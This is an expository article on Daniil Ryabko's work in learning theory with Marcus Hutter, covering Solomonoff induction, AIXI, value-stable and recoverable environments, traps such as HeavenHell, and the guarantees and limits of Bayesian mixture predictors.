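# Daniil Ryabko's learning theory, AIXI and the foundations of AGI safety

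## Background: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the problem of irreversible mistakes

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what can be inferred from data, and under what assumptions. Daniil Ryabko works on the case where data arrive in sequence from a source about which the learner knows very little. In the *Non-parametric sequential prediction project* of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, he and Peter Grünwald framed the central question as which regularities are learnable at all. Ryabko was at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and then in Inria's SequeL team in Lille. The page *Daniil Ryabko* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists 16 journal articles, 37 conference papers, a thesis and two short books between 2004 and 2020. The later book is *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). Others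 still work on problems he posed; *Uniform Testability Implies Asymmetric Testability* (2026) proves one direction of his conjecture about hypothesis testing.

Between 2006 and 2008 Ryabko wrote several papers with Marcus Hutter, who had earlier proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an unknown world. Nobody can build AIXI, but theorists use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Ryabko and Hutter asked in which unknown worlds an agent can learn to act well. The answer depends on whether the agent can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning. This is relevant to AI safety, but none of the titles dblp lists for Ryabko are about that subject, and other researchers drew the connection.

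### The agent and its environment

In each cycle of Hutter's framework, an agent takes an action and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) mentions limb movements as actions and camera images as observations. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the agent can expect from following it.

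Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, the field that studies such agents, also assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the action taken. If there are few states, the agent returns to each of them many times and can count what followed each action.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, drops the assumption because of scale. He considers an agent with something like a video camera for input, a lifetime of 2^32 cycles (about four billion), and 2^65536 possible combinations of action and perception. Such an agent will almost never see exactly the same thing twice, so he treats the complete history as the state. Because the history grows with every cycle, each state occurs at most once, and the agent can't learn by counting. It has to learn by comparing models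 of the whole environment with what has happened.

### What a mixture can predict

Prediction is the simpler case, because the forecaster only watches. Suppose it has a finite or countable list of candidate models, each of which gives a probability to every possible history. The forecaster attaches a positive weight w(ν) to each model ν, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted sum

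ξ(history) = Σ w(ν) · ν(history).

This sum is the mixture, and the initial weights are the prior. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave to the data, then rescales the weights, so models that forecast badly lose weight.

Now let μ be the true process, and assume that it is somewhere on the list. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. A guarantee follows in two lines:

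ξ(history) ≥ w(μ) · μ(history), since the sum contains the term w(μ)μ and no term is negative;

log [μ(history) / ξ(history)] ≤ log [1 / w(μ)], by rearranging and taking logarithms.

The logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per observation. Each term is the log of the ratio of the observation's true probability to the probability the mixture gave it. The expected value of a term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth, and the expected total is the log loss, which never exceeds log 1/w(μ), however long the history.

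Suppose the true model has prior weight 1/1024, or 2^-10. The mixture then loses at most 10 bits over all time. Over a million forecasts, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per forecast, and at most 100 forecasts can have an expected loss of a tenth of a bit or more. The loss is exactly 10 bits if, for example, there are 1,024 deterministic models with equal weights and each of the first ten observations rules out half of the remaining models. Each of those observations adds one bit of loss, after which only the true model remains and the forecasts are perfect.

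Ray Solomonoff, in work he developed from the 1960s on, proposed that the list include every process that a computer program can generate, with more weight on the simpler ones. His prior gives a string x the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply the program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs contribute most of the probability. Up to a constant factor, this prior is the mixture with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. The bound then becomes roughly K(μ) bits, or about a thousand bits for a process whose laws fit into a thousand-bit program.

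Hutter shows that when someone uses these forecasts to make decisions with bounded losses, such as small bets, their average loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows μ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions. He considers sequence prediction solved except for computation, which is a large exception because no program can compute K or Solomonoff's prior.

### AIXI

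AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that acts. The hypotheses are now programs q that read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. AIXI is the policy p that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q),

where the sum runs over all programs q that reproduce the history so far, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the reward that p would collect from q between now and a chosen horizon. AIXI is, in short, the policy that is optimal under the mixture. To find its next action one would lay out every possible action, every possible response, every action after that, and so on to the horizon, then work backwards, taking the maximum wherever the agent chooses and the weighted average wherever the environment responds. Programs drop out of the sum once they contradict the record, and that is the only learning there is. AIXI too is incomputable, though Hutter notes that an endless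 computation can approach its choices in the limit.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI, often described as the most intelligent agent possible, is optimal on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in each of them. Genewein and colleagues also note that because AIXI is incomputable, so is any environment that contains a copy of it. Such an environment is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI cannot model itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, and its problem is then no longer realizable.

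Even with the true environment on the list, a good average guarantees nothing about the particular environment in which the agent finds itself.

### Why acting is harder

The prediction bound still holds when the history includes the agent's actions, so the mixture's forecasts of the consequences of the actions the agent takes converge to the truth. But the agent's choices also depend on forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, and Hutter could not guarantee that those forecasts converge.

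He illustrates the difference with an environment in which one action always earns a reward and all the others never do. If there are 1,024 actions, the agent can do no better than try them one after another, and in the worst case it fails 1,023 times. The log loss on that run of failures is still only 10 bits, because the agent was nearly certain of most of them beforehand. In general, the number of errors can grow like 2^K(μ), while the log loss grows like K(μ). Learning can therefore be very slow, but once the agent finds the right action it can repeat it forever, and its average reward approaches the maximum.

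Hutter's HeavenHell example has two possible environments, and no policy does well in both. The first action determines all later rewards. In one environment, action a brings a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and action b brings 0 forever; in the other, it is the reverse. An agent that knew its environment would average 1, but an agent that does not know must choose before it has observed anything. If it picks a, it averages 0 in the environment that favours b, and vice versa. Randomising helps little, because an agent that picks a with probability p has an expected average of p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these is never more than one half.

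Prediction is almost trivial here. With a weight of one half on each environment, the mixture loses one bit on the first reward and predicts every later reward without error. But the agent learns which environment it is in only after its first action, when it is too late to use that knowledge.

A situation like the one after the wrong first move is called a trap. Some action leads there, and from there no policy can obtain the best long-run reward. One response, suggested by Hutter, is to change the standard of success and compare the agent, at each step, with the best policy from the history it has actually reached. The fatal first move then counts as one error rather than the loss of a lifetime's reward. Hutter thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. It is a fairer way to assign blame, but a poor measure of safety, because an agent stuck at zero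 reward forever still meets the standard if it makes no further errors.

### Hutter's theorem of 2002

The stricter standard requires a self-optimizing policy, a single policy that reaches the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of a class. No such policy exists for the HeavenHell class. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, then planning with a mixture is also self-optimizing for that class.

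His theorem assumes that the class of environments is finite or countable and contains the true environment, that every environment in it has a positive prior weight, that there are finitely many actions and perceptions, and that rewards are bounded. For each horizon m, the mixture-optimal policy maximises expected total reward over m cycles under the mixture. If there is any sequence of policies, one for each horizon, whose average reward approaches the optimum in every environment of the class as m grows, then the average reward of the mixture-optimal policies does so too. The theorem does not require states or the Markov property.

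The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. The mixture-optimal policy maximises this average, so its shortfall from the optimum, weighted and summed over the class, cannot exceed the rival policy's. If the rival's shortfall per cycle tends to zero in every environment, both weighted sums, taken per cycle, also tend to zero. The mixture-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment μ is at most its weighted sum divided by the prior weight w(μ). A prior weight of 1/1024 therefore multiplies the bound by 1,024, whereas in prediction it added 10 bits.

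As stated, the result concerns a family of policies, each tailored to a horizon fixed in advance, which Hutter found unattractive. A second version of the theorem covers a single policy, with future rewards discounted so that their total stays finite. If some sequence of policies reaches the optimal discounted value with probability one in every environment of the class, so does the mixture-optimal policy. The premise must hold for the actions the mixture-optimal policy takes, but these are hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove it for all action histories. This version measures value from the current history onward. HeavenHell therefore satisfies the premise trivially, because all policies are equally good after the first action, and only the average-reward version bears on irreversible mistakes.

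Applying the theorem to a class of environments requires showing that a successful policy exists for that class. Hutter did so for ergodic Markov decision processes, those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. His policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles, estimates the transition probabilities from what it observed, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a million cycles, that is about ten thousand random moves. The shortfall per cycle shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3), so for a million cycles it is about a hundredth, times a constant that depends on the environment. This policy is crude, but its existence is enough to show that the mixture-optimal policy is self-optimizing for any countable class of such processes. Repeated games, bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) and pure prediction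 also qualify.

AIXI's own class, the class of all computable environments, has no self-optimizing policy because it includes both halves of HeavenHell. Jan Leike and Hutter state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the 2002 theorem does not apply to this class. Hutter lists among AIXI's merits that "a variant is self-optimizing", but that variant is a mixture over a narrower class.

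The theorem leaves open which classes those are. Ergodicity is sufficient, but it is a condition on states, which Hutter had given up from the start. Ryabko took up this question with him in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008). They identify the difficulty, at least for countable classes, with traps, and observe that an agent needs to regain only its earlier level of reward, rather than any earlier state, and to do so quickly enough that the detour does not affect the long-run average. They call this condition value-stability.

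## 2006 to 2008: which environments let an agent recover from its mistakes

Solomonoff's mixture can learn to predict any process in a countable class, but for some countable classes of environments, no agent can learn to act well in every member. HeavenHell is one such class, with only two environments. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, start from this contrast and look for a condition on environments that would exclude such cases without again assuming states or the Markov property.

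Their first full answer was *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006). It defines value-stability (there called strong value-stability) and contains the main theorem. The 2008 journal version added a weaker condition, recoverability, and a theorem about environments where mistakes are permanent.

### Recoverable and value-stable environments

The standard of success throughout is the long-run average reward, which may not converge. Suppose an agent receives a block of ones as reward, then a block of zeros, then ones again, and so on, with each block ten times as long as everything before it. Its average then swings between about 1/12 and 11/12 forever. The upper limiting average is the highest level to which the average keeps returning (11/12 here), and the lower limiting average is the lowest (1/12).

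Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history that can occur in it, some policy still attains the best upper limiting average with probability one. No sequence of blunders, however long, puts that level out of reach. The definition puts no limit on how long the recovery takes. (Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses the same word for a different condition, whose strength depends on how the agent discounts future rewards.)

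Value-stability adds the limit. Ryabko and Hutter explain it with two people in the same environment. Person A takes k actions, possibly all bad, and then realises what the environment is and how to act in it. Person B has acted optimally from the start. Compare the rewards the two collect over the next n steps. The environment is value-stable if, for every history of k steps, A has a policy for which

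P( B's reward − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n, ε).

B's reward here is a fixed sequence of numbers, roughly what an optimal policy expects at each step, whose average tends to the best attainable value. The term d(k, ε) allows for reward lost because of A's past, and it must be o(k), meaning that d(k, ε)/k tends to zero as k grows. The term nε allows for chance, and the condition must hold for every positive ε. The right-hand side, φ(n, ε), bounds the probability that A falls short of B by more than these two terms allow. Its sum over all n must be finite, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma such failures happen only finitely often, with probability one.

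If d(k, ε) is √k, for example, A loses at most 100 units of reward from 10,000 steps of bad play. With ε at 0.01, A may trail B by up to 1,100 units over the next 100,000 steps, or about a hundredth of a unit per step. After a million bad steps, the maximum loss from bad play would be 1,000 units, a tenth as much per bad step.

The same d and φ must work for every history. The loss d may depend on how long A has been making mistakes, but not on which mistakes it made, and φ may depend on neither. Because A is told at step k which environment it is in, the condition describes the environment and involves no learning, which comes in with the theorem.

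### A policy that keeps testing better hypotheses

Theorem 3 of the 2008 paper states that for any countable class of value-stable environments there is a self-optimizing policy. The proof constructs such a policy using the complete list of environments, with the best attainable average in each and a recovery policy for every history. The only information the policy lacks is which environment is the real one.

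The agent always keeps one environment on the list as its working hypothesis and acts optimally for it. Once its average reward is close to what the hypothesis predicts, it picks another environment on the list where it could earn more, and acts for a while as if that one were real. If the higher reward doesn't come, the agent returns to its working hypothesis, brings its average closer to the predicted level than before, and tries again. It doesn't need to test environments where it could only earn less than it already does.

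The agent limits the reward it loses to tests by timing them carefully. Before each test it exploits its working hypothesis up to some step k, chosen so late that the minimum length of the test and the reward lost in recovery, d(k), are both tiny fractions of k. The test then runs until step 3k at most, and the agent stops it earlier if its reward differs from what the rival hypothesis predicts by more than the definition of value-stability allows. If the test runs its full length, the agent has earned more for 2k steps than is possible in the long run under its working hypothesis, which is evidence against that hypothesis. A test that ends early is evidence against the rival. If the agent repeated the test forever, at least one of the two would become untenable, so each pair of hypotheses needs only finitely many tests. Eventually the working hypothesis is the true environment or one that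 is indistinguishable from it given the history. The agent continues to test other environments, but the reward it loses per step to these tests tends to zero because d(k) is o(k).

In a deterministic environment a single wrong forecast refutes a hypothesis. With chance involved, the agent needs a statistical test, and it uses the mixture ξ of all environments on the list. It keeps a hypothesis ν under consideration as long as

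ν(history) / ξ(history) ≥ 2^(−s).

For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive number forever with probability one. It tends to zero for an environment incompatible with the truth in the long run. For example, two hypotheses might have equal prior weight, with a reward having probability 1/2 at each step under the true one and 3/4 under the rival. After 100 steps with 50 rewards, the rival's ratio is about one in 900,000, far below a threshold of 2^−10 (roughly one in a thousand), while the true hypothesis's ratio is close to 2.

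An unlucky run can push the true environment below the threshold. By a standard inequality for such ratios, the chance of this ever happening is at most 2^(−s). The agent raises s by one each time it rejects its working hypothesis or finds none left, so an environment it rejected by bad luck can return to the list. With probability one, s rises only finitely many times.

The guarantee is weaker for recoverable environments. Theorem 4 shows that, for any countable class of them, there is a policy that attains the best upper limiting average in each. The policy cycles through the list forever, aiming for the best average it could attain if the current candidate were the true environment, until it comes within a shrinking margin of that average or the ratio test fails. Its average gets arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often, but can be poor in between.

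### From sequence prediction to a bandit with infinitely many arms

The simplest value-stable environments are passive ones, where the agent's actions don't affect what happens. In sequence prediction, the agent might state a range for the probability of each possible next symbol and receive a reward of 1 when all the ranges are right. An agent that learns the true probabilities can answer correctly from then on, however badly it did before, so d is a constant and φ is zero.

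Every ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable too. Some policy leads from any state to any other in a finite expected time, and this time does not depend on how long the agent has been making mistakes. Once A reaches a state that the optimal policy visits, it can do as well as B from then on. Ryabko and Hutter also prove value-stability for certain processes whose states the agent observes only in part, and for environments where the past's influence on rewards fades fast enough.

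In all these cases, recovering from a mistake loses a fixed amount of reward, but the definition allows the loss to grow. To show that this makes the definition broader, Ryabko and Hutter build an environment that in general no process with finitely many states can reproduce. It is a bandit with infinitely many arms, numbered from 0, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. The agent has three actions: pull the current arm, move up one arm, or move down one. Moving gives no reward. The best attainable average reward is the least upper bound of the arms' probabilities. If no arm attains that bound, the agent has to keep moving up to better and better arms.

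In the first version, moving down takes the agent directly to arm 0. An optimal policy can climb slowly enough to be no higher than arm √t at step t. After 10,000 steps, B is therefore at arm 100 or below, and A can return to arm 0 from any arm in one move and climb to B's arm in at most 100 more. In general, recovery after k steps takes about √k moves, and the environment is value-stable (Claim 10).

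In the second version, a downward move goes down only one arm. Suppose arm 0 always gives a reward and the others never do. An agent that has climbed for 10,000 steps needs 10,000 more to get back, and B collects a reward on each of those steps. The environment is still recoverable, because the agent can always get back, but an agent that recovers after k steps loses about k in reward, so the environment isn't value-stable.

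### What goes wrong when recovery is slow

Proposition 11 shows that a loss of this size, even if temporary, can make self-optimizing impossible. It gives a countable class of deterministic environments in which an agent can always recover with a loss proportional to k, but for which no self-optimizing policy exists.

The agent has two actions, a and b. In every environment of the class, the safe action a gives a reward of 1. In the environment ν₀, b never gives a reward. In the environment ν_s, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, b gives a reward of 2, but only after the agent has played a at least s times and has played b in an unbroken run longer than the total number of times it has played a. Until then, b gives no reward, so ν_s looks exactly like ν₀.

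Suppose the agent has played a 100 times, for an average reward of 1. To find out whether b can bring a reward, it has to play b 100 times without any, which lowers its average to 1/2 by step 200. If the environment is ν_s with s no greater than 100, the next play of b and every later one bring a reward of 2, and the reward lost during the test soon stops mattering. If b still brings no reward, the agent has ruled out ν₁ to ν₁₀₀, but not ν₁₀₁ or any later environment.

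It can go back to playing a and rebuild its average, which is about 0.99 once it has played a 10,000 times in all. But the next test takes 10,000 unrewarded plays, which bring the average back to just under 1/2. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the length of the test grows with the wait. Every policy therefore fails in at least one environment in the class. An agent that stops testing at some point will earn 1 per step instead of 2 in every environment ν_s it has not ruled out. An agent that tests forever has a lower limiting average of at most 1/2 in ν₀, where always playing a would have given it 1.

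The same example shows what Theorem 4 guarantees. All these environments are recoverable, so some policy attains the best upper limiting average in each. In ν₀, an agent following such a policy waits between tests until its average is back near 1, then lets it fall to 1/2 again, and repeats this forever. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the bad periods, each longer than the last, are acceptable.

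The difficulty is that the list is infinite. If the class ended at ν₁₀₀, a single test after 100 plays of a would be conclusive, and the lost reward would have no effect on the long-run average. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) base an impossibility proof on a similar construction, in which the agent can get a reward only after a long run without any.

### Countability, necessity and speed

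Theorem 3 requires a countable class of environments, and Claim 12 shows that one cannot simply drop this requirement. The counterexample treats every infinite sequence of zeros and ones as a separate environment, in which the agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next symbol. Recovery is as easy as it can be in these environments, since a mistake never loses the agent more than one unit of reward. Yet for any guessing rule, some sequence contradicts the rule's guess at every step, and the rule earns nothing on that sequence. Therefore no agent can learn the whole class.

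The countability requirement does not exclude any computable models, because there are only countably many programs. It excludes families with continuous parameters, such as the set of all ergodic Markov decision processes, for which other researchers had already found self-optimizing policies by other means. Ryabko and Hutter thought the main open problem was to find when the requirement can be dropped.

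A class can be learnable even if its environments are not value-stable. Claim 13 removes ν₀ from the class of Proposition 11. None of the remaining environments is value-stable, but an agent can now keep testing b after longer and longer spells of a, knowing that some test will succeed. Once one does, the agent plays b forever and its average reward tends to 2. Adding ν₀ back makes the class unlearnable again, even though ν₀ is itself value-stable. Learnability is therefore a property of the whole class, and no condition on individual environments can be both necessary and sufficient for it. In practice value-stability is still useful, because verifying it is usually much easier than constructing a self-optimizing policy directly.

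The theorem guarantees that the average reward converges, but it gives no bound on how long this takes, which is a more serious limitation for any application. The true environment may be far down the list, and the agent may spend any length of time on the hypotheses before it.

Ryabko obtained rates a few years later by assuming more. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013), the agent has a finite set of ways to summarise its history as a state. At least one of them turns the environment into a Markov decision process with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, but the agent doesn't know which one does or what the probabilities are. In the 2008 setting, the agent knows every candidate environment completely, but the list may be infinite and the environments need not be Markov. The 2013 algorithm tries each summary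 in turn, then uses the most promising one for as long as the rewards stay high enough. As in 2008, the agent judges a hypothesis by the reward it gets from using it, so a wrong model that leads to high reward does no harm.

The regret, measured against the best policy for the correct summary, grows like T^(2/3) over T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 units in a million steps, or a hundredth of a unit per step. However, one term in the bound can be as large as 2^D, where D is the expected time to travel between the two states furthest apart. For D = 30, this makes the bound uninformative for about the first billion steps. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) removes this term and improves the rate to √T, up to logarithms. No better dependence on T is possible, even for an agent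 that knows the right summary in advance. *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends the T^(2/3) result to a countably infinite set of summaries. All this work still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it too excludes traps.

### Permanent mistakes and the consequence for AIXI

Ryabko and Hutter also asked what an agent can achieve when some mistakes are permanent. They define each environment's worst-case value as the greatest long-run average reward that remains attainable with certainty after every possible finite history. Theorem 6 states that an agent can achieve at least this value in every environment of a countable class if temporary losses relative to it are short in the same sense as before. Without that condition, an agent can still reach the corresponding level for the upper limiting average.

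The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the environment. If the worst possible sequence of moves cuts the attainable average reward from 1 to 0.6, the theorem guarantees 0.6. In HeavenHell the worst-case value is 0, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem distinguishes damage that an agent can repair from damage that it can't, but it doesn't provide a way to avoid irreparable damage.

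The results matter for AIXI when combined with Hutter's 2002 theorem. By that theorem, if a single policy succeeds in every environment of a countable class, planning with a mixture over the class succeeds too. By Theorem 3, such a policy exists when the environments are value-stable. Hutter's theorem concerns expected average reward compared with the best obtainable up to a horizon fixed in advance, while Theorem 3 concerns the average reached in the limit with probability one. When the best fixed-horizon average tends to the same limit, as it does in finite ergodic Markov decision processes, success in the second sense implies success in the first, because rewards are bounded. A mixture over a countable class of value-stable environments that meet this condition is therefore self-optimizing.

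Neither theorem applies to AIXI's own class of environments, which includes HeavenHell, and excluding traps would not be enough. The environments of Proposition 11 are all computable and recoverable, so even the class of computable environments without traps has no self-optimizing policy. One would also have to exclude environments where recovery is slow. Hutter notes that this approach gives a separate agent for each class of environments, whereas AIXI is a single agent for all of them. The designer of a narrower agent also has to assume that the real world belongs to the chosen class. No finite history can confirm this, since any untried action may lead to a trap.

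Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, cite value-stability for this reason. They prove limits on the number of errors an agent makes relative to the best policy from its current history, a standard that even an agent in a trap can meet. They consider such limits more directly meaningful in ergodic or value-stable environments, where the agent can always recover. Elsewhere they suggest that an agent first rule out every action that leads to disaster in any environment it considers possible, then choose optimistically among the rest. In HeavenHell this rules out both actions, so the agent has to consider both again.

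## 2007 to 2026: what a mixture of models can predict, and what happens when the truth is not among them

Ryabko and Hutter's theorem about agents covers only countable classes of environments, and the guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture covers only countable lists of models. Ryabko's work on prediction goes beyond countable classes. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) links the problem to intelligent agents, which can't find good behaviour in an unknown world unless they can predict how the relevant parts of it will respond. Those responses depend on the agent's actions and change as it explores, so forecasting methods built for sources with fixed statistics don't apply.

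### Classes too large to list

The simplest class that cannot be listed is the set of coins with unknown bias. It has one process for every number between 0 and 1, so no mixture can give each of them a positive weight. A mixture over only the fractions still works, because on any data a mixture loses at most as much as any one of its components plus log 1/w, where w is that component's prior weight. Suppose the coin's true bias is 1/√2, about 0.70711. Over a million tosses, the component with bias 707/1000 loses on average only about 0.04 bits more than a predictor that knows the true bias, and closer fractions make the extra loss per toss as small as we like. Boris Ryabko showed in 1988 that a countable mixture of predictors for every finite length of memory can also predict all stationary processes, those whose statistics do not change over time.

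In 2007 Ryabko and Hutter looked for the general principle behind such cases. A mixture ρ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true process μ gives it. They let the fraction shrink with the length n of the history:

ρ(history) ≥ c(n) · μ(history).

The log loss is then at most log 1/c(n), so the average loss per step tends to zero if log 1/c(n) grows more slowly than n. If c(n) shrinks like 1/n², the total loss after a million steps is at most about 40 bits. If it shrinks like 2^(−n), the bound gives no useful guarantee, because a predictor that always assigns each symbol probability 1/2 meets it for every process with two symbols.

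Ryabko then proved that if some predictor's average log loss tends to zero on every process in a class, the same is true of some mixture of countably many members of that class. The result holds for any class of processes, countable or not, and doesn't require the class to have parameters or any other structure.

The proof starts from the successful predictor, ρ, and a fixed length n, for which there are finitely many possible sequences. A sequence is marked for a process in the class if the process gives it at least 1/n of the probability that ρ gives it. Data from a process fall among its marked sequences with probability at least 1 − 1/n. Processes are then picked one at a time, each chosen so that its marked sequences add the most probability under ρ to those already covered. The additions do not overlap and never increase, so the k-th is at most 1/k. The number of picks needed to cover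 nearly everything that any process in the class is likely to produce therefore grows more slowly than any exponential in n. A mixture of the picks gives each covered sequence a large enough share of ρ's probability to keep the extra loss per step small. Combining these mixtures for all n still uses only countably many processes.

For many real sources, such as share prices or the next letter of a text, no predictor's average loss can be expected to vanish. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, extended the theorem to these cases by showing that some countable mixture over a class always attains the lowest worst-case average loss possible for that class. One example is the class of all sequences of zeros and ones in which every odd-numbered symbol is 0 and the others are arbitrary. No predictor can guarantee an average loss below half a bit per symbol on this class.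 For each n, a mixture can divide a weight of about 1/n² equally among the allowed sequences that contain only zeros after step n. After a million symbols, this mixture has lost at most about 500,041 bits, of which 500,000 were unavoidable.

### The price of using a mixture

These results concern the limit, and a mixture might still do badly for a very long time. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, ruled this out. For any class and any rival predictor, there is a mixture over the class that, after n steps, has lost at most

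8 log n + O(log log n)

bits more than the rival, at every n and for every process in the class. The logarithms are binary, so the main term is about 160 bits after a million steps, or 0.00016 bits per forecast.

The log n term is negligible when the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to n, but it is large for easy classes. For example, Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias forecasts heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k heads in n tosses, and it loses at most log(n+1), or 20 bits in a million tosses. Ryabko doesn't know whether the log n term is necessary.

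Ryabko proved that no constant can bound how much more a mixture loses than a rival predictor, using the class of all sequences that contain only zeros from some point on. The rival is a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits in n steps. Take any mixture over the class, and let r(n) be the weight it gives to sequences that have a 1 at step n or later. Since every sequence in the class settles to zeros, r(n) tends to zero. There are 2^(n−1) possible beginnings with a 1 at step n, and they share a weight of at most r(n), so the mixture loses at least n − 1 + log 1/r(n) bits on one of them. If r(n) is a thousandth, that is about 9 bits more than the coin, and the excess grows without limit as n increases. The example rules out only a single constant that holds for all sequences and all times. On each single sequence in the class, the mixture's total loss stays bounded, while the coin's grows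 forever.

A larger gap in the theory is that nobody knows in general how to find the right prior. The proofs build the mixture from a predictor that already succeeds, so they don't help someone who knows only the class. Recipes exist for some classes. One is to mix over a countable set of processes that comes arbitrarily close to every member, such as, for coins, those whose bias is a fraction. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* gives another, which adds up, over all sequences of length n, the highest probability that any process in the class gives each sequence. If the total grows more slowly than exponentially, Ryabko can construct a predictor directly. For coins the total is at most n + 1. For the class of all deterministic binary sequences it is 2^n, and no predictor succeeds on that class. For stationary processes the total is at least 2^n/n, yet a predictor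 exists, so a large total does not rule one out. Ryabko considers a general method for constructing the prior the most important open question in this line of work.

Solomonoff's mixture predicts every computable process, but the search is still necessary because the mixture is uncomputable. Ryabko also has the philosophical reservation that predicting all computable processes is the final goal only for someone who accepts that all probabilities in the world are computable. The mixture does predict some processes outside its list, including coins whose bias no program can compute. But it can't predict everything, because every predictor fails on some sequence.

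### Things a mixture can't do

If the true process may lie outside the class, the problem is non-realizable, and the class can serve only as a set of predictors to compare against. The aim is then low regret on data from any source, where regret is the loss beyond that of the best predictor in the class. For a countable class, the mixture still achieves this, because the inequality for components holds for any data. Even in an uncomputable world, Solomonoff's mixture loses at most a constant more than any given computable model. But this guarantee is relative, so if every model in the class predicts badly, the mixture may too.

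For uncountable classes, even the relative guarantee can fail. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a class for which some predictor has vanishing average regret, but no mixture over the class does, whatever its prior.

The symbols are 0, 1 and 2. A coin gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. The class has one model for each sequence typical of this coin, roughly each sequence of zeros and ones in which a third of the symbols are ones in the long run. Each model forecasts exactly as the coin would as long as the data match its own sequence. After the first mismatch, it forecasts 2 with certainty forever.

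When the data is a typical sequence, the model built on that sequence loses log 3, or 1.585 bits, on each 1 and log 1.5, or 0.585 bits, on each 0, for an average of 0.918 bits per symbol. The original coin, which is not in the class, has the same average loss on every typical sequence. Ryabko's successful predictor averages the coin with two other predictors that handle all remaining kinds of data, which adds at most 1.585 bits to the total loss.

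A mixture over the class does much worse. After n symbols, every model whose sequence has departed from the data has probability zero, which leaves

mixture(data) = coin(data) · W(data),

where W(data) is the prior weight of all models whose sequences begin with the data seen so far. The first factor loses 0.918 bits per symbol, as before. The second has to single out one of roughly 2^(0.918n) typical beginnings, and since their weights add up to at most 1, this loses another 0.918 bits per symbol on average. The total is 1.837 bits per symbol. Uniform guessing among the three symbols loses only 1.585. Over 1,000 symbols, the coin loses about 918 bits, uniform guessing 1,585 and the mixture 1,837.

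This can happen only if the class is uncountable. With a countable list, the model for the true sequence has some fixed weight w, and W never falls below it, so the second loss never exceeds log 1/w. In Ryabko's class no prior can give every sequence a positive weight, and on most of them W keeps shrinking. The counterexample therefore doesn't affect Solomonoff's mixture or AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs and thus countable.

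The comparison with guessing also depends on the models in the class giving many sequences probability zero. If each model is averaged with uniform guessing before mixing, no mixture loses much more than 1.585 bits per symbol, but the regret per symbol still does not vanish. Ryabko argues, without a general proof, that other standard ways of combining predictors fail on the same example. They all penalise each model for being one of many, and the models in this example already give the data so little probability that any penalty is too much.

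### Ryabko's advice on choosing models

Ryabko concludes from these opposite results that a forecaster should choose a class large enough to contain the true process, even if the best average loss for that class is well above zero. Some mixture is nearly optimal if the class contains the true process, but every mixture may be useless if it doesn't. When part of a process is unknown, he suggests letting that part be completely arbitrary and using fair coin flips as the prior for it.

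Following the recommendation can make prediction worse, since every addition to the class can raise even the best predictor's loss. At the extreme, the class of all processes certainly contains the truth, but the best predictor for it is uniform guessing. The argument is also weaker for countable classes, where a mixture does not do much worse than its best component even if the class leaves out the truth.

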